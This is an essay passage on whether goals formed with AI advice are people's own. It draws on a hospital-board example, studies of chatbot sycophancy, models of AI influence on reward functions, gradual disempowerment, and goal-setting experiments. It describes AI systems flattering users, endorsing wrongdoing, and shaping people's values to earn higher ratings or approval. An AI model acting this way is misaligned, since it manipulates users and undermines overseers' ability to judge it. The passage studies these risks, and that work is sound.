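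Asking what would make the member drop the aim is more informative. Suppose a member repeats the argument in the adviser's paper that local clinics would prevent one admission in ten. Someone can ask what the member would do if the true figure were one in fifty. If the member would go back to the aim of shorter waits, their support for clinics depends on that reason, and they have made the reason their own. If they would keep the aim anyway and can't say why, their support never depended on the reason they gave. Members can also write down their reasons for and against each aim before they see the adviser's, so that a later reader can tell which ones they already had.

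### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

People might guard against borrowed reasons by preferring advisers who share their values. The best evidence on this is *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, whose participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who values kindness above achievement, the three advisers replied as follows:

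- The adviser that matched both the decision and the reasons recommended the party, because being there shows care for the friend.
- The adviser that matched only the decision recommended the party, because it would strengthen the person's reputation.
- The adviser that matched only the reasons recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared only their reasons (40%, as mentioned earlier), followed by the one that shared both their reasons and their decision (31%) and the one that shared only their decision (29%). This is encouraging because it suggests that people want more from advice than agreement.

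The small gap between 31% and 29% is less encouraging. Both advisers recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and participants showed no detectable preference for the one whose reasons they shared. A board that already likes an aim may be similarly careless about the reasons offered for it. However, the study inferred the "decision" from the questionnaire, and participants might not have chosen it themselves. Participants also said only whom they would ask, and the study didn't measure whose reasons they later adopted.

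Participants' preference for shared reasons faded when they chose advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted no AI adviser rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting on their behalf. People with more sharply ranked values were more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. The people most likely to accept an adviser's help may therefore be those with the least settled priorities, who have less to compare its reasons with.

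### An aim handed back stronger

An adviser can also influence a goal it did not propose. AI researchers use "sycophancy" for language models' tendency to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice, statements about harmful acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. They endorsed the user's actions in 51% of the Reddit cases, although the forum had judged all of those users to be in the wrong. Some of the models tested, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, are now old, so current systems may do better or worse.

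Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right", about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined a conflict and read a single reply, and those who read an affirming reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right. Telling participants that the reply came from a human or an AI did not change these effects.

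The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments also concerned past quarrels, not future aims. But they show that an adviser's agreement or disagreement can change how sure people are of a position they already held.

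People are unlikely to notice this for themselves. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that participants called the affirming and disapproving chatbots objective at the same rate. They also rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of their effect. A chatbot could have the same effect on a career goal if it told a student how well medicine suits her and never mentioned the debt or the partner who would have to move.

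Sycophancy is hard to detect with any of the tests so far. If the student arrived wanting to be a doctor, a trace of the chat shows that the goal came from her, a comparison of before and after shows no change, and she now endorses the goal more firmly than before. The goal is hers, but a sycophantic adviser may have made it much harder for her to give up, and her added certainty is no evidence that she has thought it through. People who write down their aims before a chat should therefore also note how sure they are of each one. If their confidence rises afterwards, they can check whether they learned anything that justifies it.

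### Telling the board how its aim arose

To apply Christman's test to the hospital board, someone who had no part in the proposal speaks to each of the seven members who voted for it. The conversations are private because people who voted in public may not want to back down in front of colleagues. Each member hears the same account, including that the adviser's aim replaced a different one in the chair's note and that the adviser also wrote the case for the new aim.

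Each member has a few days to think and then says whether they would withdraw their vote. If two would and five would not, the aim keeps exactly the five votes it needs.

The two who would withdraw may have different reasons. One says she thought the chair had proposed the aim, and would have asked for alternatives if she had known otherwise. The other says he won't take strategy from a machine, but admits he would have accepted the same paper from a consultant. Only the first objects to how the board was led to the aim. The second dislikes the source, which is a poor guide to whether it influenced him. Both Landes and Cheng found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but were no less influenced by them.

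The five who stand by the aim should also be asked why. The member who had studied the hospital's figures says that the same frail patients come back every winter, a reason that isn't in the adviser's paper. The other four repeat the paper. When asked what would change their minds, two of them say they would go back to aiming for shorter waits if the clinics prevented few admissions, so they have made the adviser's reason their own. The remaining two can't think of anything that would change their minds.

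Five board members therefore endorse the aim by Christman's simple question, but only three do so for reasons they would act on. Even those three could be in Beth's position. If months of talking to the adviser have taught them to care more about frail patients at home than about people waiting for surgery, they will judge the aim's history by that priority and find little to object to.

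## The circularity in judging who is in control

If the board members learned their present priorities from the adviser, their approval of the aim can't show that it is theirs. The same problem arises whenever an AI system has helped people to want something and someone cites that desire as proof that those people are in control.

### The argument in steps

1. Someone concludes that people are in control because outcomes match their goals.
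2. An AI system helped to produce those goals.
3. The match therefore shows only that outcomes fit goals the AI system helped to produce.
4. If the AI system had supplied every goal and people had adopted them all, outcomes could match just as well.
5. So a match can't show that people set the goals.

If control means setting and getting goals, outcomes that match people's goals are good evidence that they got them but no evidence that they set them. Chin and colleagues write control as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for pursuing it. The function returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. It does not depend on where g came from, so a person can count as in control of a goal that an AI adviser gave them. Chin and colleagues avoid this circularity by also requiring that the person can set goals and change them later.

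Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose a hospital achieves 70% of the aims its board thinks of and 70% of the aims an AI adviser suggests. We then can't tell from a success whose aim it was. If the adviser tends to suggest easy aims and the hospital achieves 90% of those, a success raises the chance that the aim was the adviser's from even odds to 56%. Something similar happened in the study by Kim and colleagues, where assistants raised their success rate by introducing requirements that they fulfilled in the same turn.

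The mistake also appears in definitions of safe AI. Mitelut and colleagues quote a definition under which an AI system is aligned with humans if it doesn't do things we would judge to be bad. A system could meet that definition by changing what we judge to be bad. In their own model, human judgment and the AI system influence each other.

None of this proves that the AI system is in control. Outcomes could match the goals just as well if the board had ignored its adviser. It's also possible that nobody is in control. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, for instance when the system merely disrupts how they make decisions.

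The circularity also arises only where the AI system influenced the standard. The pump maker wanted to double its foreign sales before it asked for advice, so it can judge the move into India by sales figures without circularity. For a top-level goal, there may be no standard that the AI system hasn't influenced, and this limits each of the earlier tests. Even the chair's note, the starting point for tracing the aim and for measuring influence, may reflect an earlier chat with an AI system. A member who knows about a rival aim can't really choose it if the adviser has taught her to find it unattractive.

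### A two-step example

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues turn the circularity into a mathematical problem. A reward function gives each action a score that represents how much a person values it. Most methods for training AI systems assume this function stays the same, but Carroll and colleagues let it change, including as a result of the AI system's actions.

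At each step t, the world is in a state sₜ and the person is in a "cognitive state" θₜ, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The AI system takes an action aₜ, which may change both states. The person's evaluation of that action is R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the difficulty is deciding which θ to use.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self or leaves him that way. The usual Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing the conspiracy theories at −100. The influenced Bob scores doing nothing at −100 and showing the conspiracy theories at 100. Suppose Bob starts as his usual self and the AI system acts twice.

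| Whose scores count | Do nothing twice | Influence Bob twice |
|---|---|---|
| The usual Bob's, at both steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 − 100 = −200 |
| The influenced Bob's, at both steps | −100 − 100 = −200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Those of whichever Bob exists at each step | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Those of whichever Bob exists at the end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

The first two rows contain opposite verdicts on the same events. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning no course of action is best according to every set of values the person could come to have.

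The numbers in the last row show the circularity. The Bob who exists at the end approves whether the AI system does nothing or influences him, and he approves more strongly if it influences him. His approval therefore can't show whether the AI system should have influenced him.

The scores alone don't justify siding with the usual Bob, as most people would. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores in another example, where Diana is lying tired on her sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but the energised Diana is glad of it and wants more. Here many people would side with the energised Diana. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the scores can favour both the usual Bob and the energised Diana, so someone has to decide which changes in a person are good.

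### Judging by earlier values

One way to avoid the circularity is to judge a goal by the values the person held before the AI system advised them. A statement of aims written beforehand can record those values. The adviser then can't earn approval by changing the person's mind, but every change of mind, good or bad, counts against it.

Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If its developers permanently set its standard of success while he still approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, it will encourage those patterns, even though he might have come to question them. Likewise, if Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist, an AI system following his earlier values would try to keep him one, and to change him back if he ever stopped believing.

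Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) mentions a fictional case that makes the cost clearer. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and lies to slave hunters to protect him, though he sincerely believes this is wrong. An adviser loyal to Huck's considered values would have told him to hand Jim over.

An AI system that follows a person's earlier values won't necessarily leave the person alone. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he wouldn't enjoy it. An AI system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

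A variation is to judge by the values the person would have developed without the AI system. This allows for growing up and changing one's mind, but only in ways that would have happened anyway, so a chatbot could never be credited with helping someone develop better values. Nobody can observe those values either, for the same reason that nobody can observe what the hospital board would have chosen without advice.

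### Judging by present values

Judging by what people want now respects their right to change, but it rewards an adviser for changing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is built to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, so the assistant has done well by the values she now holds.

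In Bob's case, the incentive to influence him grows with the number of steps. If each action is scored by the values Bob holds at that moment, influencing him for n steps scores 100n − 200, because the first step scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Doing nothing scores 10n. Influence therefore scores less than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for simple cases in which the influence can't be undone, that if the influenced person can give higher scores on average than the uninfluenced person ever would, influence becomes the best policy once the AI system plans far enough ahead.

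Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, get clicks today and lose readers' trust later, and a short-sighted system would ignore the later loss. The problem also applies to real chatbots. Many developers train them on people's ratings of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues compare to letting the person at the end do the scoring. A model can then improve its rating by giving a better answer or by making the rater think better of the answer, for example through flattery.

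Lang calls the choice between earlier and present values the Anchoring Problem. He is writing about personalised AI advisers, which would help people live better by their own standards rather than by a fixed creed. Such an adviser can "drop anchor" by holding users to the values they started with, but it may then resist a real change of heart. It can also "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values users now profess, which may help them excuse their own weakness.

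Suppose a vegetarian staying with a host family asks an adviser whether to eat the meat dish they have offered. The adviser reminds her that she wants to give up meat, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her values, or she may still hold them and be denying it because the dish smells good. Saying she "never" cared about vegetarianism suggests a misunderstanding, and saying she "no longer" cares suggests a change, but she could say either as an excuse.

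To judge whose goal it is, we also have to consider a fourth explanation, that the vegetarian may have changed her values because of what the adviser said last month. Lang discusses this possibility separately, as the "interference problem". He notes that people may accept an adviser's description of them because the adviser seems to know them better than they know themselves, and that the description can then come true.

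### Judging by idealised values

If both earlier and present values are suspect, one could judge by the values a person would hold under better conditions. Carroll and colleagues quote a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to use what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. By this standard, influence is welcome when it leads someone towards those values rather than away from them.

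Someone has to work out what those values are, but nobody can be put into the ideal state and asked. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who developed a similar idea in 1952, thought an ideal observer would have to know everything. Inferring the values from people's actual choices would require a complete account of human error, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will produce one. They also doubt that each person has a single set of true values.

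In practice, an AI system may do the idealising. Lang's adviser would build two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to become, and give the advice most likely to bring the first closer to the second. He intends both models to come from the user's own testimony and behaviour, and to remain open to correction. Even so, the adviser builds the model of the better self and then judges its own advice by that model. Suppose a student tells the adviser that she wants to "do some good". If the adviser models her better self as a surgeon, its advice to study medicine will score well, and she will seem to be making progress towards her own ideal.

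### Judging by a higher goal

A more modest approach is to judge the new goal by a broader one that the adviser did not change. Chin and colleagues count having misaligned goals as one way to lose control, alongside being unable to set or change goals. They call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if it gets in the way. In their example, recommended content gradually radicalises someone who wants a fair and peaceful society. The person still wants such a society but now pursues goals that undermine it. Chin and colleagues argue that this person has lost control even if they achieve all the new goals.

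This test is less circular than asking the person, because whether one goal helps another is partly a matter of fact. The radicalised person may be sure that violence will bring peace, and be wrong. Misalignment can also arise slowly or from a poor measure of success. For example, a hospital that wants healthier patients and measures this by how few it admits could meet its target by turning sick people away.

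But the test requires a broader goal that is definite and that AI hasn't influenced. The hospital's goal of "patients' health" probably hasn't been influenced, but it's too vague to determine whether frail people at home or people waiting for surgery should come first. A person who talks to a chatbot about the meaning of life may have no uninfluenced goal left to appeal to. The radicalised person would pass the test if the recommended content had also made them stop caring about peace.

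### Limiting the process

Another response is to limit how an adviser may affect a person's values, rather than ask whose values should count. Carroll and colleagues consider forbidding any influence on the person's reward function. In most of their examples, the only acceptable policy is then to do nothing. The rule would rule out teachers and therapists as well as manipulators.

They also propose a gentler rule, which they call unambiguous desirability. An AI system may influence someone only if every set of values the person could come to hold rates the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats according to every set of values. The rule allows an adviser to teach someone to read, assuming the person would approve both before and after learning. But because any possible set of values can rule out a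 policy, the rule permits only inaction in the cases of Bob and Diana, so Diana stays on the sofa.

In the kind of conversation Lang proposes, which he calls co-reasoning, the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. When the user says they have a new value, the adviser asks what changed, and it asks for more explanation if the change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. The user has to prove only that the change is real, not that the new value is good. If this stays unclear, the adviser doesn't change its picture of the user. Meanwhile, the user makes the decisions, and the adviser has to be able to explain its doubts.

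Co-reasoning would probably catch a passing mood or a convenient excuse, but it is less suited to catching the adviser's own influence, because the adviser runs the check. An adviser that has persuaded someone to want a goal has usually supplied good reasons for it, and the person can repeat them when asked what changed. Lang notices a related problem. If users could also personalise the adviser's rules for accepting or rejecting a change of values, the adviser might have to approve a change to those rules, and would then give up the authority it used to approve the change. He concludes that users can't be allowed to personalise these rules, which means that developers have to choose them.

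Mitelut and colleagues would judge separately how well an AI system satisfies people's wishes and how it affects their future ability to choose. They also suggest hard limits on its influence over people's values. Measuring the two effects separately is useful because satisfying people while leaving them with fewer options would no longer count as a success. However, they think AI systems must increasingly do the measuring, since people won't be able to foresee the effects of very capable systems. This makes the judgment circular again, because people would be relying on AI systems to judge whether AI systems had left them free to choose.

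### Treating control as a matter of degree

All of these standards assume that the question of who is in control has a definite answer. Chin and colleagues reject this. They describe control as relative to a person or group and to a level of goal, and they don't think anyone ever has all of it. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. One party can also gain control without another losing it. A hospital board and its adviser might both contribute to an aim, with the board deciding whom the hospital should serve and the adviser deciding how to word the aim.

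Treating control as a matter of degree is more realistic than a yes or no, and it avoids treating every piece of advice as a small takeover. But a degree of control still needs a reference point. To say that the board is 70% in control of its aim, we have to compare the aim with the board's values, and its earlier, present and idealised values may each give a different percentage.

Measuring control by degree can also hide a slow change. Suppose each year's advice replaces a tenth of what a person cares about, and someone compares the person's priorities each year with the previous year's. Each comparison shows 90% of the priorities unchanged, but after ten years only about 35% of the original ones remain. The person may be happy with all of these changes, and some would have happened without advice, but the yearly comparisons would not show how large the total change was. Keeping the oldest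 dated statement of the person's priorities, as well as the latest one, avoids this problem.

### When advised goals shape the next adviser

The circularity increases when goals influenced by AI advice affect the AI systems that advise people later. Developers train models on what people write and how they rate answers, and they design products around what customers ask for. If earlier AI advice has changed what people write, prefer and ask for, it will also partly shape the next system.

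Carroll and colleagues explain why retraining a model on fresh human feedback may not correct drift. Once the AI system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will request more conspiracy theories when asked again for his preferences.

An invented calculation shows what a check on such a loop would miss. Suppose a country's hospitals want to spend 20% of new money on community care, while AI systems recommend 50%. Each year the hospitals move towards the recommendation, and the developers retrain the systems to move towards what the hospitals had wanted. In one version, the hospitals close 20% of the gap each year and the AI systems close 50%. In the other, the rates are swapped.

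| Year | Hospitals want / AI recommends, if the AI moves more | Hospitals want / AI recommends, if hospitals move more | Gap in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 50% | 20% / 50% | 30 points |
| 1 | 26% / 35% | 35% / 44% | 9 points |
| 2 | 27.8% / 30.5% | 39.5% / 42.2% | 2.7 points |

The gap shrinks at the same speed in both versions, so anyone who tracked only the match between human wishes and AI recommendations would report the same success. But the hospitals end up near 29% in the first version and near 41% in the second. To tell the two versions apart, someone has to know where the hospitals began. Real values don't lie on a single scale, and people also learn from each other and from events, so the calculation doesn't predict how fast such a change would happen.

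Anthropic, which develops Claude, faces a small version of this loop. It trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the values and character it wants the model to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it asks Claude models for feedback on the document. It adds that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

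That is the correct response to the circularity, and it applies equally to people who endorse goals that Claude helped them form. An objection from a model trained to accept the constitution is better evidence than its agreement, just as an objection from a board member who has read only the adviser's case is better evidence than a yes vote. Still, if Claude's comments change the constitution, the new text will shape the next Claude, which will also be asked for comments. Anthropic's staff decide what to change, but their judgment is an independent check only as far as they form it without Claude. AI systems now take part in much of the research that produces their successors.

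### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, voters, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over more of these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. According to Chin and colleagues' summary, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

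This argument runs into the circularity when it turns to culture. People normally notice that an economy or government is failing them because they are dissatisfied with it. If AI systems also produce much of what people read and watch, and advise them on what to hope for, people may lower or redirect their hopes to suit the institutions they have. They would then say in surveys that they are content, but their answers would be as little use as Bob's after he has been influenced. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much influence people still have, as well as limiting AI systems' influence and strengthening people's.

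Lang objects that worries of this kind come down to an old problem, because advertisers, political campaigns, friends and relatives already influence people's values, often without their consent. He expects many separate personal advisers to be less dangerous than one central system. His point about existing influences is fair, but his prediction is weaker because the advisers may not be very separate. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

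Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, deny that there was ever any control to lose. They regard control over politics or public debate as a fantasy, since such systems follow their own logic and outsiders can only disturb them. Chin and colleagues answer that a government that can usually steer events towards its goals is in a different position from one that can't, even if neither has full control. Similarly, people can have more or less part in choosing their goals, even though they have never chosen them free of influence.

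One could also object that people who want to keep their influence could ask their AI advisers how to do so, and that good advisers would warn them in time. This may be the most hopeful reply, but it depends on people continuing to want influence and on advisers not talking them out of it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a gradual loss of influence but don't measure one, so their argument is best read as a description of what could go wrong and why ordinary signs of satisfaction might not reveal it.

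### Two reference points for the hospital board

Suppose the hospital pursues the new aim for five years, and admissions fall by 10% and waits for surgery grow by three weeks. Suppose also that the chair's original aim would have left admissions unchanged and shortened waits by four weeks.

The earlier reference point is the set of values behind the chair's note. Suppose these values give 3 points for each week cut from the waiting time and 1 point for each 1% fall in admissions. The later reference point is what the board cares about after years of working with the adviser, with the weights reversed.

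| Values used | New aim | Chair's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 − 9 = 1 | 12 |
| Later | 30 − 3 = 27 | 4 |

The new aim is a great success by the members' later values, and they will sincerely say that they got what they wanted. It was a poor choice by their earlier values, though still slightly better than no change. Whether the advice passes Carroll and colleagues' rule also depends on what the board would have done without the adviser. If the board would have done nothing, the advice passes, because the new aim is better than no change by both sets of values. If it would have pursued the chair's aim, the advice fails, because by the earlier values that aim scores 12 and the new one scores 1.

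Neither reference point is obviously right. The earlier values come from one person's note, and the other members may never have shared them. The whole board holds the later values, but the adviser helped form them.

It helps to ask whether the board learned something or came to care about something different. Carroll and colleagues think a change that comes only from new beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, although they warn that the two kinds of change are hard to separate. One member pointed out that the same frail patients come back every winter. If the chair, knowing this when writing the note, would have chosen the new aim by the note's own values, the adviser led the board to an aim that its earlier values also support. If the chair would still have put waiting times first, the board now has different priorities, and whether the aim is its own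 depends on whether one judges by its earlier values or its current ones.

The chair has spent twelve turns discussing the aim with the adviser, so is no longer the best person to answer. One option is to show the note and the winter figures, without the adviser's case, to a former board member who left before the consultation, and ask which aim they would have chosen.

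## Evidence from personal decisions

Researchers can compare many people who get goals or advice from an AI system with similar people who don't. This is an alternative to consulting a former board member, which isn't an option when a person asks a chatbot what to aim for in their own life. Only some of the findings concern goals, and the rest concern only plans.

### Early experiments with goal-setting software

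Falk Lieder's research group in Germany ran two experiments before ChatGPT existed. González Cruz, Prentice and Lieder (2021) tested a chatbot that helped people break their life goals down into actions. They surveyed participants a week and a month later and found no overall effect on people's progress toward their goals. An exploratory analysis suggested that the chatbot did help with goals that seemed hard to act on. Participants supplied the life goals themselves, so the experiment tested help with planning.

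In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a program that recommends which goal to pursue first. Each user entered at least five goals, broke them into milestones, estimated the hours they would take, and rated each goal's value as a percentage of their most important life goal. The program then recommended the goal whose next milestone offered the most value per hour of work. The 259 participants either received this recommendation, received a random goal from their own list, or chose a goal without the program.

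Participants rated the program's picks as less useful and less interesting than random picks or the goals people chose for themselves. Lieder and colleagues suspect this happened because the program divided each goal's value by the hours it would take. Suppose someone gives a value of 100 to writing a novel, which would take 1,000 hours, and 5 to tidying the garage, which would take 10. The novel is worth 0.1 per hour and the garage 0.5, so the program recommends the garage. The program correctly applied a rule that didn't capture what its designers wanted.

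People were also less motivated to pursue a suggested goal than one they had chosen themselves. The median rating was 8 out of 10 for self-chosen goals, 6.3 for the program's picks and 6 for random picks. Every suggested goal came from the user's own list, so where the goals came from can't explain the difference. People may prefer to choose for themselves. But those who did were rating the goal they had just called their most important, and a goal lower on anyone's list would probably be less motivating.

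### Goals written by an AI

Language models can write goals as well as rank them. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's motivation. In early 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made any New Year's resolutions. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding or frustrating.

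The researchers then randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three of their own. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals in the first person, based on each participant's reflection. These participants had to retype the goals word for word so that both groups did some typing.

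The table shows the average ratings. Participants gave all of them except the first, which came from a second language model. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations (d). By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large.

| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the goals met the SMART criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
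| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving them (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15 (could be chance) |

The AI's goals were much better formed, and human raters who checked 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But the people who received the AI's goals felt less psychological ownership of them. This is the feeling that something is "mine", which the researchers measured with statements such as "I feel like these are *my* goals". Ownership differs from endorsement because a person can feel ownership without reflecting on the goal, or can reflect on someone else's proposal and accept it. Ownership ratings varied more than twice as much among people with AI-written goals as among the others, so some participants felt far more ownership of the AI's goals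 than others did.

Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had taken at least one step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. On average, people who wrote their own goals had acted on 65% of them, while those with AI-written goals had acted on 48%. People who wrote their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember them by.

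These figures are self-reported, and any concrete step counted. People who choose their own goals may pick something they are already working on, which makes it easier to report a step. Still, nobody had asked the second group whether they accepted the AI's goals, so their later actions are useful evidence of whether they adopted them.

The results concern goals, since the AI decided what people would aim for. But these goals were small compared with choosing a career, because the SMART format favours concrete targets with deadlines. The AI also worded the goals, so the experiment can't show whether people minded its choice of goals or its wording.

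### Why people did less about the AI's goals

To explain the gap, Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. For commitment, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Receiving AI-written goals lowered ownership by about 2 points.
2. Within each group, people who felt one point more ownership were about 0.64 points more committed.
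3. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 points, which is most of the 1.5-point gap in commitment.

By similar calculations, ownership accounted for between 84% and 108% of the gap in each of the other ratings. A share above 100% means the gap would have reversed slightly if both groups had felt equal ownership. The quality of the goals' form explained none of the gap in ownership, commitment, importance or confidence, and mainly affected how difficult the goals looked.

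Ownership explained only 32% of the gap in what people did, and the estimate was so uncertain that the true share could be close to zero. Most of the gap therefore has another explanation, and one possibility is memory, since people can't act on a goal they have forgotten.

The researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, but not how much ownership people felt. They argue that the direction of cause is clear because they measured ownership before anyone could act. This rules out the possibility that acting on a goal created the sense of ownership, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a goal that was wrong for the person from the start. Suppose a student writes that chemistry was the hardest part of her year, and the AI gives her the goal of raising her chemistry grade. If she wants to leave science, that could cause her both to feel little ownership of the goal and to do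 little about it. The SMART scores can't exclude this, because they mostly measure a goal's form and not its fit with the person.

The two explanations have different implications for whose goal it is. If people reject AI-written goals because the goals don't suit them, low ownership is useful information about the goal. If they reject them only because an AI wrote them, they are reacting to the source, like the board member who would have accepted the same paper from a consultant. The experiment can't distinguish these reactions, but one that gave people their own goals back, labelled as AI-written, could.

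### People with less confidence in themselves

Before writing their reflections, participants completed a questionnaire about general self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with tasks and reach one's goals. AI authorship reduced ownership at every level of self-efficacy, but most among people who scored low. This loss of ownership lowered commitment by about 1.57 points among people one standard deviation below the average, about 55% more than the 1.01-point drop among people one standard deviation above it.

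Chi and colleagues argue from older research that people who doubt themselves are the most likely to seek an AI's help. If so, a person might ask for a goal because she doubts her own judgment, and then find that it doesn't feel like hers. But the experiment assigned AI-written goals to people who had not asked for them, and those who do ask may react differently. The interaction between self-efficacy and authorship was also small, explaining an extra 1.5% of the variation in ownership.

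### A coach that asked questions

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, gave the AI a different job. They asked 517 employed people in the UK and the US to set three career goals for the coming month, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **No support.** People typed in their goals directly.
- **A written questionnaire.** People spent at least 20 minutes answering questions about their career, what energised them and their priorities, and then entered their goals.
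- **An AI coach.** People talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It covered similar topics and helped them formulate their goals.

Two weeks later, the researchers had usable answers from 323 people. On a 7-point scale, average progress was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The coach's advantage over no support was modest (d = 0.33), and its advantage over the questionnaire was so small (d = 0.08) that it could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire's score may be inflated, though, because its 20-minute minimum led 53 people to quit, and those who stayed may have been unusually determined.

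Schimpf and colleagues attribute the coach's benefit over the questionnaire to accountability, the feeling that one will have to answer for one's progress. People who talked to the coach felt 0.51 points more accountable than people who completed the questionnaire, and each point of accountability was associated with 0.29 points more progress, which gives an indirect effect of 0.15 points. But the total difference in progress between the two groups was only 0.11 points and could be zero, so there may be no benefit to explain. The coach did have a reliable benefit over no support, but the researchers found no significant effect through accountability in that comparison.

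Accountability may help people pursue goals, but it isn't evidence of who set those goals. For example, a woman can feel answerable to a chatbot for an ambition she has had since childhood.

The researchers also measured self-concordance, which is how well a goal fits a person's own interests and values. Participants rated how much they were pursuing each goal out of enjoyment or conviction, and how much out of guilt or outside pressure. The researchers subtracted the second rating from the first. The average scores were about the same in all three groups, so as far as participants could judge, the coach had not changed how well their goals fit their values.

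The coach did affect which goals people set. Although the task was to set career goals, 40.3% of the goals in the coached group were about something else, compared with 13.2% with no support and 10.6% with the questionnaire. The coach was instructed to follow the user's priorities and not to force outside goals on them, so it may have freed people to name what they cared about most. But the conversation may instead have led them to aims they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. The researchers planned this analysis only after the experiment and used a language model to sort the goals, so it needs repeating. Still, it shows why an unchanged self-concordance score is poor evidence that an adviser left people's goals alone.

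The main difference between the two experiments is that Chi's AI wrote people's goals for them, while Schimpf's helped people choose and word their own. The groups that worked without an AI also differed. Chi's participants had reflected on their year and learned what a SMART goal was, so they were more like the people who completed Schimpf's questionnaire than those who received no support. Compared with people who reflected and then set their own goals, those who had an AI coach made little or no more progress, and those whose goals were replaced by an AI made less.

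Chi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, run by some of the researchers behind the coaching study, in which chatbots gave people guidance, suggestions and feedback as they set their goals. The goals were better formed, but people were no more committed to them and no more likely to intend to act. This is further evidence that wording a goal well does little to motivate people.

### Low ownership as a check on AI-written goals

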